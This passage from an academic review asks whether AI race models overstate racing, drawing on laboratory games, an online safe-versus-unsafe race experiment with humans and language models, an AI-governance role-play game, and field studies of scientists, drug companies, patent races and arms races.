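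The four versions of the game differed in what the players knew, how they started and whether they could bargain. In one, neither player could see how many rockets the other had. In another, one player started with half a rocket, which made an exact balance of power impossible. The fourth version kept this head start and also let the players bargain over 7 dollars in each round until someone struck. If they agreed on a division, they received their shares instead of their usual earnings for that round.

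| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets (maximum 12 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible weapons, equal start | 29 | 45% | 7.22 |
| Hidden weapons, equal start | 29 | 10% | 7.60 |
| Visible weapons, unequal start | 30 | 70% | 2.43 |
| Visible weapons, unequal start, trade | 26 | 27% | 3.27 |

Mistakes alone can't explain the strikes. When weapons were visible and both players started equal, people struck only when they had more rockets than their opponent. In 17 pairs, one player gained a lead, and a strike followed in 13 of them, usually at once. In 12 other pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so they stayed level to the end and kept the peace at the highest possible cost.

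Abbink and colleagues attribute the arming mainly to fear. A player who expects the opponent to keep buying rockets may also strike early to avoid the cost of keeping up. In an earlier version of the game, which had no arms race, up to 80 per cent of participants struck even though they gained nothing by it.

Hiding the weapons made strikes much rarer, because nobody could be sure of being ahead. One player was ahead in 16 of these pairs, but none of those pairs had a strike. The players still spent about as much on rockets as before. If the same is true of states competing over AI, secrecy might discourage them from attacking each other's projects without slowing the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, secrecy even makes racing more likely.

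When one side had a head start, the players spent less on rockets, partly because strikes ended many of the arms races early. Nine of the 30 players with the advantage struck in the first round. In four other pairs, the player who started behind overtook the leader and struck. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, so a large lead seems to have been safer than a narrow one.

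Trade reduced the strike rate from 70 to 27 per cent, because a strike now ended a valuable exchange. It did not significantly change how much the players spent on weapons. Commercial ties between rivals may therefore make an attack less likely without stopping either side from building up its capabilities.

### Fighting before the rival becomes stronger

A state may also attack because it expects a rival to become too strong later. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested this in *Preventive Wars* with a game between a rising and a declining player. In each of two stages, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens and cancels any earlier division, and the winner takes all 20 tokens from the two stages. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but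 only 30 per cent in the second.

Fighting immediately therefore earns the declining player 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage, and the declining player can't rely on promises about the second stage because they will then be too weak to enforce them. A selfish player who isn't averse to risk should always fight.

Abbink and colleagues compared this game with two others in which theory predicts peace. In one, the declining player had a 70 per cent chance of winning the first fight, so fighting was worth 9 tokens and the rising player could offer enough to prevent it. In the other, the chance remained 80 per cent but the rising player's offer for the second stage was binding.

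| Version | Predicted share of first-stage fights | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power, promises not binding | 100% | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power | 0% | 41% |
| Large shift in power, binding promises | 0% | 44% |

The theory overstates conflict where it predicts war and understates it where it predicts peace. Both effects were in the predicted direction, but they were 16 and 12 percentage points instead of the predicted 100. A model of an AI race could make the same mistake by predicting that a binding agreement would end all racing when it would only make racing somewhat less common.

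Part of the gap arose because many offers were too small. Even when promises were binding, the rising player offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 per cent of cases. The declining player chose to fight after 60 per cent of these offers, but after only 32 per cent of the sufficient ones. In further versions of the game, Abbink and colleagues found that communication and repeated play with the same partner both made war less likely. Very high costs of fighting almost eliminated war when the first offer was generous enough.

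### A single prize, sunk spending and fear of attack

The traveller's dilemma and the centipede game reward cooperation more than most of these games. Two travellers who make high claims both earn more, and every pass in the centipede game shown earlier doubles the total. In a contest, the prize is fixed and only one player can win, so restraint can only save money. Sheremeta reports that players stayed closer to equilibrium when experimenters divided the prize in proportion to spending instead of giving it all to one winner. This may be because nobody enjoyed winning outright or because the payoffs were easier to understand. An AI market shared by several profitable companies should therefore produce less overspending than a race for one decisive breakthrough.

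Spending in a contest is also sunk, so the loser can't get it back. Participants spent less when they had earned their money beforehand, or received it in small portions, than when the experimenter gave it to them as a lump sum. The usual experiments may therefore exaggerate how freely people compete with their own money. It is less clear that they exaggerate how freely AI labs compete, since labs spend large sums that investors have given them.

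Fear matters most where holding back alone is dangerous. In the traveller's dilemma with a bonus of 5 cents, a traveller who claims more than the other loses almost nothing, whereas a player who doesn't arm in the first-strike game can lose nearly everything. Consistent with this, people make low claims in the traveller's dilemma when the bonus is large. A company that releases its product a few months late is usually in a position closer to the traveller's dilemma with a small bonus, while a government that expects a rival's AI to disable its defences is closer to the first-strike game.

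None of these games measures racing directly, because the players spend money or buy weapons instead of giving up safety. Overspending becomes racing if it takes resources away from safety, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where each firm divides a fixed budget between speed and safety. A lab that can raise more money might overspend on speed without cutting its safety work.

The evidence also matters more for some race models than others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts zero safety for two equally capable teams, so real teams can't race more than it predicts. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms still spend something on safety in equilibrium, but they would spend less if they behaved like the participants in contest experiments.

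## Experiments in which people play an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, is the most direct test of whether people race as much as theory predicts, because players chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han based the game on the earlier model by Han and colleagues in which developers imitate strategies that earn more.

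### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays its users to take part in studies. Each participant played one race against a stranger. In the instructions, the two players represented rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points that round than a safe one, whatever the rival did. Players could see each other's earlier choices, progress and accumulated risk.

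Every race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so players never knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a risk of 30 per cent. Tied players faced the same kind of risk. A loser faced no such risk and kept the points from the individual rounds.

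The table shows how many points a player can expect from the whole race if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Mutual safety earns players far more than mutual racing when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, but slightly less when it is 10 per cent.

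### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on a participant's general attitude to risk, which they measured by having people choose one of six gambles for real money.

The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Their choice of gamble didn't predict how they played the race.

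The experimenters had also noticed that many people started with an unsafe choice and then responded to what the rival did, so they revised their model to reflect this. The new version predicted clearer differences at low risk, so they added the treatment with a maximum of 10 per cent. Participants in that treatment made the unsafe choice 64.0 per cent of the time. The difference from each of the other treatments is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for three comparisons).

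Even this difference is doubtful. The tests treat the two players in a race as independent, although they respond to each other. In regressions that allow for this and for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, the maximum risk has no significant effect. The experimenters suggest that the history of the race explains later choices better than the treatment does, but the maximum risk has no significant effect even before they add that history to the regression. The groups also differed in nationality and in when they played. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the low-risk group, which played later, but only 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

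A ninefold increase in the maximum risk reduced racing by at most about 8 percentage points in these averages, and perhaps not at all. This is surprising because, if two players always race, the same increase cuts their expected earnings from 61.2 points to 6.8.

### Responding to the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then used logistic regressions to look for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. A positive coefficient means that a factor is associated with more unsafe choices. Because they decided on these analyses after seeing the data, the patterns need confirmation in a new experiment.

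The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose unsafe when their rival had done so in the previous round. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player who was safe in the previous round. If such a player would choose unsafe 50 per cent of the time after a safe move by the rival, they would do so 65 per cent of the time after an unsafe one. The corresponding figure for a player who was unsafe in the previous round is 73 per cent, although the evidence that the two cases differ is weak. This pattern resembles the conditional cooperation common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

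People who started the race with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later. The coefficient is 0.291 when the regression leaves out the events of the race and 0.217 when it includes them, and only the first is significant at the 5 per cent level.

The effect of race position, which gives the paper its title, is much less clear. It depends on what both players did in the previous round, as the next table shows. The table's coefficients are sums of terms from the fullest regression.

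| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.170 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.205 |

After a round in which both players were safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for one who was level, which fits the idea that people race because they are afraid of falling behind. But among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. In a simpler regression with a single effect of position for all players, being ahead was associated with slightly more racing, but not significantly. Even the negative effect in the first row is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113).

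Part of the problem is that unsafe choices put people ahead. Someone inclined to race will often be in the lead and will often race again, even if being ahead doesn't affect their choice. Experimenters could separate the effect of leading from the inclination to race by giving randomly chosen players a head start, much as Kassab and Xie did in their patent race.

The response to the rival is also weaker in the mixed-effects regression that the experimenters planned in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reciprocity may therefore come from differences between pairs, although a pair can also become more unsafe than others because its members copy each other. The strongest predictor in the regression is the player's own last move, with a coefficient of −0.620. Other things being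 equal, people were less likely to choose unsafe after an unsafe move of their own than after a safe one.

### How much racing equilibrium predicts

To find the equilibria, Fernández Domingos and Han simplify the game by limiting each player to four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, tit-for-tat, and a version of tit-for-tat that starts unsafe instead of safe.

With a maximum risk of 10 or 60 per cent, both players choose the unsafe option in every round of every symmetric equilibrium. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to play tit-for-tat, and since both start safe, neither ever chooses the unsafe option. The paper doesn't compare these predictions with the actual rates of unsafe choices, but its tables contain the data needed to do so. The third column below gives the prediction when players can choose only between the two unconditional strategies,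 always safe and always unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe choices, four strategies | Predicted unsafe choices, two strategies | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% or 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% or 100% | 56% |

At the lowest risk, people raced 36 percentage points less than the four-strategy game predicts. They raced 44 points less than predicted at the middle risk and 56 points more at the highest. Averaged over the three treatments, the predicted rate of 67 per cent is fairly close to the actual 59 per cent only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The theory is worst at predicting the response to risk. It predicts that racing will disappear when the risk rises from the middle level to the highest, but the actual rate didn't change.

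Random mistakes would pull all three rates towards 50 per cent, and they could account for much of the gap in the first two treatments. In the third, mistakes alone should have left the rate below 50 per cent. But players who expect their rivals to make mistakes have reason to race more. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival tosses a coin in every round, a player who is always safe expects about 8 points, because they lose the race if the rival is unsafe even once. Always being unsafe earns about 12. Tit-for-tat earns about 25, because it often leads to a tie at a moderate risk. Copying the rival, as many participants seem to have done, was therefore a more sensible reply to an erratic opponent than always being safe.

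Fernández Domingos and Han also simulate a population that learns by imitation, much as in Han and colleagues' original model. When simulated players respond strongly to differences in earnings, their behaviour is close to the four-strategy equilibrium. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same game with AI players, calculates that 99, 98 and 2 per cent of choices are unsafe in this version. The imitation model can reproduce the human results, but Fernández Domingos and Han have to assume that players respond very weakly to earnings. In the fitted version, a player who compares strategies and finds one that earns 50 points more adopts it only 62 per cent of the time.

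### Testing the benchmark

The conclusion that theory overstated racing in two treatments and understated it in the third depends on which strategies the players can use. If they can only choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, mutual safety and mutual racing are both equilibria at a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent. The game is then a stag hunt, so there is no single prediction to test.

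Risk dominance would restore the original predictions. Based on the table of expected points, a player who considers only these two strategies should be safe at a maximum risk of 60 per cent only if the rival is at least 68 per cent likely to be safe. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance that the rival will be safe is enough. Racing is therefore risk dominant in the middle treatment, and safety is risk dominant in the high-risk one. But people behaved the same in both treatments, which this theory also fails to predict.

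In the middle treatment, though, a player gains little by racing against a cooperative rival. Two tit-for-tat players can each expect 59 points. If one of them starts by playing unsafe instead, that player can expect about 62, a gain worth only 5 pence. The gain disappears once the maximum risk exceeds about 65 per cent, so mutual tit-for-tat is close to an equilibrium here. A participant could easily have missed the difference or thought it too small to matter.

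The prediction of no racing at 90 per cent is weaker still, because it depends on leaving out other strategies open to the participants. Suppose both players intend to be safe throughout, but one switches to unsafe from the fifth round on. This puts the switcher half a step ahead, and the rival can never catch up, since nobody can move faster than 1.5 steps per round. If the race ends after the fifth round, the switcher's risk of a setback is only 18 per cent. Averaged over all possible lengths of the race, switching is worth at least 64 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Mutual safety is therefore not an equilibrium of the full game. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, switching is worth at least 81 points, so the safe equilibrium of the two-strategy game disappears there as well.

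Constant racing isn't an equilibrium at 90 per cent risk either. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, faces no risk and expects 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for always being unsafe. Any equilibrium at this level of risk must therefore contain both safe and unsafe rounds, so the observed 56 per cent could be more or less racing than a full analysis would predict.

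The evidence that theory overstates racing is strongest in the low-risk treatment. In that treatment, a player whose rival is safe in any round can take a permanent lead at very little risk by being unsafe from then on, and a player whose rival always races gains nothing by being safe. The participants still made safe choices 36 per cent of the time, which contradicts the equilibrium. However, two racers earn slightly more than two safe players in this treatment, so there was hardly any dilemma for the participants' restraint to solve.

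### How the game differs from a race between labs

The risk in the experiment was private, whereas a lab that fell behind in a real race could still suffer from a disaster caused by the leader. Fernández Domingos and Han chose private risk to isolate individual incentives, so their results provide little evidence about how people would respond to a shared danger. The results are more relevant to models like Han and colleagues', where the setback is private, than to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's or Tan's.

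The stakes were also small. A point was worth 2 pence, so the prize was £2, and an unsafe choice brought less than 3 extra pence in that round. With so little money at stake, some participants may have responded to the meaning of the words "safe" and "unsafe" instead of calculating what each choice would earn, which would reduce racing. Others may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, as people do in contests, which would increase it. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

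Each participant played one race as an individual, with no investors or voters to answer to, and couldn't talk to the rival. Earlier experiments suggest that communication makes people more cooperative and that groups compete harder than individuals, so it is hard to tell in which direction these simplifications bias the result. Of the 471 people recruited, 27 failed a required comprehension test and 340 completed the study.

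The experiment also does not measure how much racing is due to competition, because everyone had a rival and the rewards for beating that rival were the same in all three treatments. A comparison with people who developed the technology alone, or who shared the prize regardless of who came first, would show how many of the unsafe choices were a response to competition.

### Language models in the same race

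AI systems cost far less than human participants in such experiments, which makes them attractive substitutes. In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race against copies of themselves. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 human participants.

The models differed widely. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to the human rate of 56 per cent, but the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people did next, hardly helped to predict that model's choices.

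People also differed more from each other than copies of the same language model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by computer into eleven patterns of play. People played all eleven, whereas three mostly safe patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races. This variety is a problem for any race model that describes all developers with one strategy, even if the model gets the average amount of racing right.

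Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, in 72 per cent of rounds when it was 60 per cent, and in 54 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average of 33 per cent implies that it was mostly safe at the middle risk too. It therefore chose whichever of the two constant strategies was better for both players together. This kind of coordination is easier for a model playing against a copy of itself than for a lab facing a competitor with different aims.

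Pham and colleagues also tested comprehension, because a model can make a sensible-looking choice without understanding the game. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
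| Update the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model got the rules right but couldn't reliably keep track of a race or work out what a choice was worth. It wasn't one of the seven models compared with people, and most of those were probably more capable. The test therefore shows that a model can play the game without understanding it, but not whether the seven models understood it.

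How the researchers described the game also affected choices. In one trial, they showed the player a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice. Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the card contained no new rules. In another, they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in different ways. The story affected behaviour when P meant safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical. The player in this trial had also failed a comprehension test, so its choices can't be read as a strategy.

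Instructions about character had an even larger effect. Telling a model to act as a very cautious or a very adventurous executive changed its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human participants, measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with racing (−0.015). A simulation in which language models play the leaders of AI labs may therefore reflect the researchers' instructions more than how real leaders would behave.

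Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Neither result shows the steady increase in racing that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts as the number of firms grows. But the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding players. No comparable experiment with human groups has used this game.

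### Intelligence Rising

A different kind of evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, although some at conferences had up to 60. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

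The players form four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and decides how to divide its research between making AI more capable and making it safer. It can keep its decisions secret. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a full game takes four to five hours.

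Racing was much more common here than in the online experiment. When all research was public, the companies almost always tried to advance as fast as possible. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own research until shortly before the end. In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced kind of AI, the facilitator offered it the option of waiting. No team delayed because of an immediate safety concern, although many players knew a good deal about the dangers.

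Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, a government that was about to lose the race attacked the frontrunner to stop it. This recalls the experiment in which people armed themselves against opponents who had nothing to gain from a strike. Often several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and a dice roll then determined whether each system was safe.

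These results can't show whether race models overstate racing, because there is no equilibrium to compare them with. The game sets conditions for winning and a way for all teams to lose together, but it doesn't assign a numerical payoff to each outcome. Teams can also take actions the designers didn't anticipate, and the facilitator decides whether those actions succeed, partly by rolling dice. Nobody can therefore calculate a team's best response to the other teams' strategies. A team that deploys an unsafe system may be making a mistake or playing well in a game that rewards being first.

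The designers also built some of the racing into the game. They wanted companies to get ahead of regulation unless governments acted early, and they set a faster pace of progress than they expected at the time. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator sometimes asked each of them in secret whether it wanted to cheat, which may have led players to consider cheating when they otherwise wouldn't have. Because players were acting a part, they may have done what they thought a ruthless company would do. Many came from groups interested in AI risk and probably knew the argument that competition leads to racing. If so, the results partly reflect players' beliefs about AI companies, and their agreement with race models isn't independent support for those models.

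Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their method. The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. The facilitators filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't report how often most of the events occurred.

The time limit may also be a large part of why players refused to delay deployment. A session has to end after a few hours, so a team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance of winning and never sees the benefit of a safer system. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round have the same problem. Some players did pause development earlier in the game, before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe.

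## How firms, scientists and states behaved in earlier races

The fourth premise of the case against race models is that AI labs and states behave like the people in the experiments. Scientists, companies and governments have often competed for prizes far larger than a few dollars, so their behaviour can help test this premise. But researchers don't set the payoffs outside the laboratory, so they can rarely calculate how much racing to expect in equilibrium. They can usually test only whether competitors respond to incentives in the predicted direction.

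### Scientists who rush to publish

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, face a choice much like the one in race models. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, but careful work takes time. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a team that decides how long to work on a project before publishing. Taking longer improves the result but increases the risk that a rival will publish first. Promising projects attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects and do them least well.

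Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals require biologists to deposit their results. Each was the first structure of its protein in the archive. They measured a project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Their quality index combines three technical measures, including how fine a detail the data resolve and how well the model of the protein fits them.

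Teams finished projects at the 90th percentile of potential about two and a half months (11 per cent) faster than projects at the 10th percentile, and the quality of the high-potential projects was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The measure of speed covers only the time from collecting the experimental data to depositing the structure, so it leaves out earlier work on the project.

Important proteins might simply be harder to work with, but controlling for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimate by only a tenth. Lead scientists also did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their other projects, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in this comparison.

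The most informative comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published only 19 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with 83 per cent for other teams, so they had less reason to worry about coming first. They spent slightly longer on high-potential projects. If hidden difficulties affected both kinds of team equally, competition made the other teams finish high-potential projects more than four months faster and lowered the quality of those projects by 0.4 standard deviations. On low-potential projects, both kinds of team produced work of about the same quality.

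A survey experiment produced similar results. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that a rival was almost certainly working on it too. This group said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they probably had no rival. They also planned slightly fewer checks, which lowered an index of care by 3.4 per cent. In a larger survey, scientists in other fields responded similarly.

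These scientists give up quality to be faster, which is what racing means here. Training and a reputation for careful work do not prevent it. The results support the direction of the model's predictions, but they can't show whether scientists race more or less than equilibrium implies, since Hill and Stein did not calculate an equilibrium amount. Some of the extra speed is also not racing, because competition in the survey cut the planned time by about a third but hardly changed the planned checks.

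Poor work in structural biology is also easier to fix than an AI disaster would be. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost a total of between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. A scientist who rushes mainly creates work and expense for later researchers, whereas an AI developer who might suffer from a disaster caused by rushing has another reason to be careful. The study may therefore exaggerate how readily such a developer would race.

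### What scientists think second place costs

How much a scientist should hurry depends on how bad it is to be "scooped", or beaten to publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this using 1,611 races in which two or more teams had independently deposited the same structure before any of them published. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning ones, which gave the loser 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. Models of a winner-take-all race assume that the loser gets nothing.

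Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they expected. The survey described a very promising project that a competitor had beaten to publication in the journal *Science*, so it is fairer to compare their answers with the middle column of the table, which covers races of that kind.

| | All projects in the archive | Projects most like the one in the survey | What biologists expected |
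|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped paper is published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Biologists overestimated both the chance of being scooped and the citations they would lose, and the two errors multiply. A biologist with average beliefs would expect the risk of being scooped at this stage to reduce a paper's citations by 0.27 × 59 = 16 per cent. In the comparable races, the reduction was about 0.08 × 14 = 1 per cent. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine.

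If scientists are also this pessimistic while they are still working, they race more than they would with accurate beliefs. A race model that used the true rewards would then predict too little racing. The same could happen in AI if labs overestimate how much they would lose by coming second.

But the survey does not measure how much the fear speeds up research, and part of the fear may be justified. Scientists who lost a race received 20 per cent fewer citations for their later work and were 6 per cent less likely to be depositing structures five years later. The main estimates also cover only teams that had nearly finished. Teams that were scooped earlier but still completed their projects received 28 per cent fewer citations, and teams that gave up don't appear in the data.

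The remaining teams did not hurry after losing. Those scooped before depositing their results took 1.4 years longer than those scooped afterwards. They tended to add more structures to their papers and to write more about what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to improve their own. Scientists could do this because second place still had some value and the winner's results were public. A lab that loses a race for a decisive military technology might have neither advantage.

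A lab's reputation also affected its share of the citations. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one received 65 per cent of their combined citations, but a little-known lab that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent. Well-known labs therefore had less to lose by coming second, yet in the survey they expected nearly as large a penalty as other labs did.

### Drug companies and patent races

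One might expect companies to respond more calmly than scientists, since they can employ people to study their competitors. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) examined internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. Economists had suggested that research becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company spends too much, if only the first to find a drug profits from it.

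Cockburn and Henderson found that a company's research spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending, after accounting for events that affected all the companies, such as new scientific opportunities. They also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well. The companies seem to have learned from each other, whereas in a winner-take-all race a rival's success should leave less to discover.

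This looks like less racing than the most extreme models predict, but the evidence is indirect. Cockburn and Henderson point out that many patterns of spending are consistent with some strategic equilibrium, so a weak correlation does not prove that the companies ignored each other. They also had no measure of the benefits to society, so they could not say whether the industry spent too much. Their data cover how much the companies spent, but not whether the companies neglected the safety of their drugs.

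*Strategic Research and Development Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry* uses data on the last stage of clinical trials to estimate a model in which companies respond to competitors. It finds that faster approval and longer protection from competition would intensify rivalry but could still encourage more companies to enter that stage. The model assumes equilibrium behaviour, so its results can't test whether companies behave that way.

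Patent races are difficult to observe because the loser normally gets no patent. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identify them from US patent office records. The office keeps applications secret for about 18 months, so two companies can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. When an examiner later rejects part of one application because an earlier one already covers it, Thompson and Kuhn treat the pair as a race.

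By this measure, 10 to 11 per cent of patents were part of a race. Early models predicted that the follower would drop out as soon as its rival took a small lead. The method only counts races in which both companies stay in long enough to apply for a patent, so it would find none if companies behaved like that. Real companies evidently persist for longer, as many participants did in the laboratory patent races. But the method misses races in which one company gave up early, so it can't show how often the early models are right.

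Losers also keep more than those models assume. An application that loses some of its claims can still lead to a narrower patent on the rest. Thompson and Kuhn sum up the difference as "winner takes all" in theory and "winner takes more" in practice. Winners were 11 per cent more likely than losers to do related research afterwards and did 14 per cent more of it. However, losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Thompson worked.

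The largest companies won about as many races as they lost, and winning one had no detectable effect on their profits or research budgets. In the traveller's dilemma, people undercut each other much less when the bonus for doing so is small. A company with hundreds of projects often has similarly little to gain from winning a single race, unlike a company that stakes its future on one technology. The patent records don't measure quality or safety, so they can't show what the companies gave up to be first.

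### Whether firms learn to play the equilibrium

Even if inexperienced firms misjudge their rivals, they might learn from competition or go out of business. Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao studied this in *Who Thinks about the Competition?* (2011), using the local telephone markets that the United States opened to new companies in 1996. A market that looks attractive is a poor choice if many competitors also enter it. More experienced and better-educated managers tended to choose markets with fewer competitors.

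Goldfarb and Xiao explained this with a model similar to level-k reasoning, in which managers differ in how well they anticipate what others will do. Managers who were better at this were more likely to succeed later, and the average ability in the industry was higher after many companies had failed. In the early years, some companies competed harder than was good for them because they did not think enough about their rivals. A standard equilibrium model would not have predicted this pattern, but it would have fitted better once the industry had matured.

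In the Texas electricity market, by contrast, small power companies competed less than equilibrium predicts. Companies submitted bids stating how much electricity they would supply at each price. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller found in 2008 that the largest companies bid close to the profit-maximising amounts, while small ones asked such high prices that they sold too little. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019), Hortaçsu, Puller and two other economists attributed the persistent differences to strategic sophistication, which increased with a company's size. The small companies' bidding made the market less efficient.

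Companies can also approach equilibrium gradually. In *Just Starting Out* (2018), Ulrich Doraszelski, Gregory Lewis and Ariel Pakes followed a new market for a service that keeps Britain's electricity grid stable. Prices fluctuated for several years before settling at a level consistent with equilibrium. Until then, models in which companies learn from past behaviour predicted prices better than an equilibrium model did.

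So firms' mistakes do not consistently make them more cooperative, and equilibrium predictions fit large or experienced firms best. This weakens the case for using experiments on students to predict how large AI companies will behave. But the companies in these studies learned from repeated auctions or from competitors' failures, and a race that happens only once would not allow such learning. None of these markets involved a choice between speed and safety, and in all of them it was hard or impossible for one firm's mistake to ruin everyone else.

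### Whether states respond to each other's weapons

The best-known model of arms races does not assume that states reason strategically at all. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, proposed that each state builds weapons in reaction to the other's. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains, the change in state A's weapons *x* depends on its rival's weapons *y*:

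d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *k* measures how strongly A reacts to its rival, *a* is the "fatigue" caused by the cost of A's own weapons, and *g* is a constant "grievance". A similar equation describes state B. Richardson wrote that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

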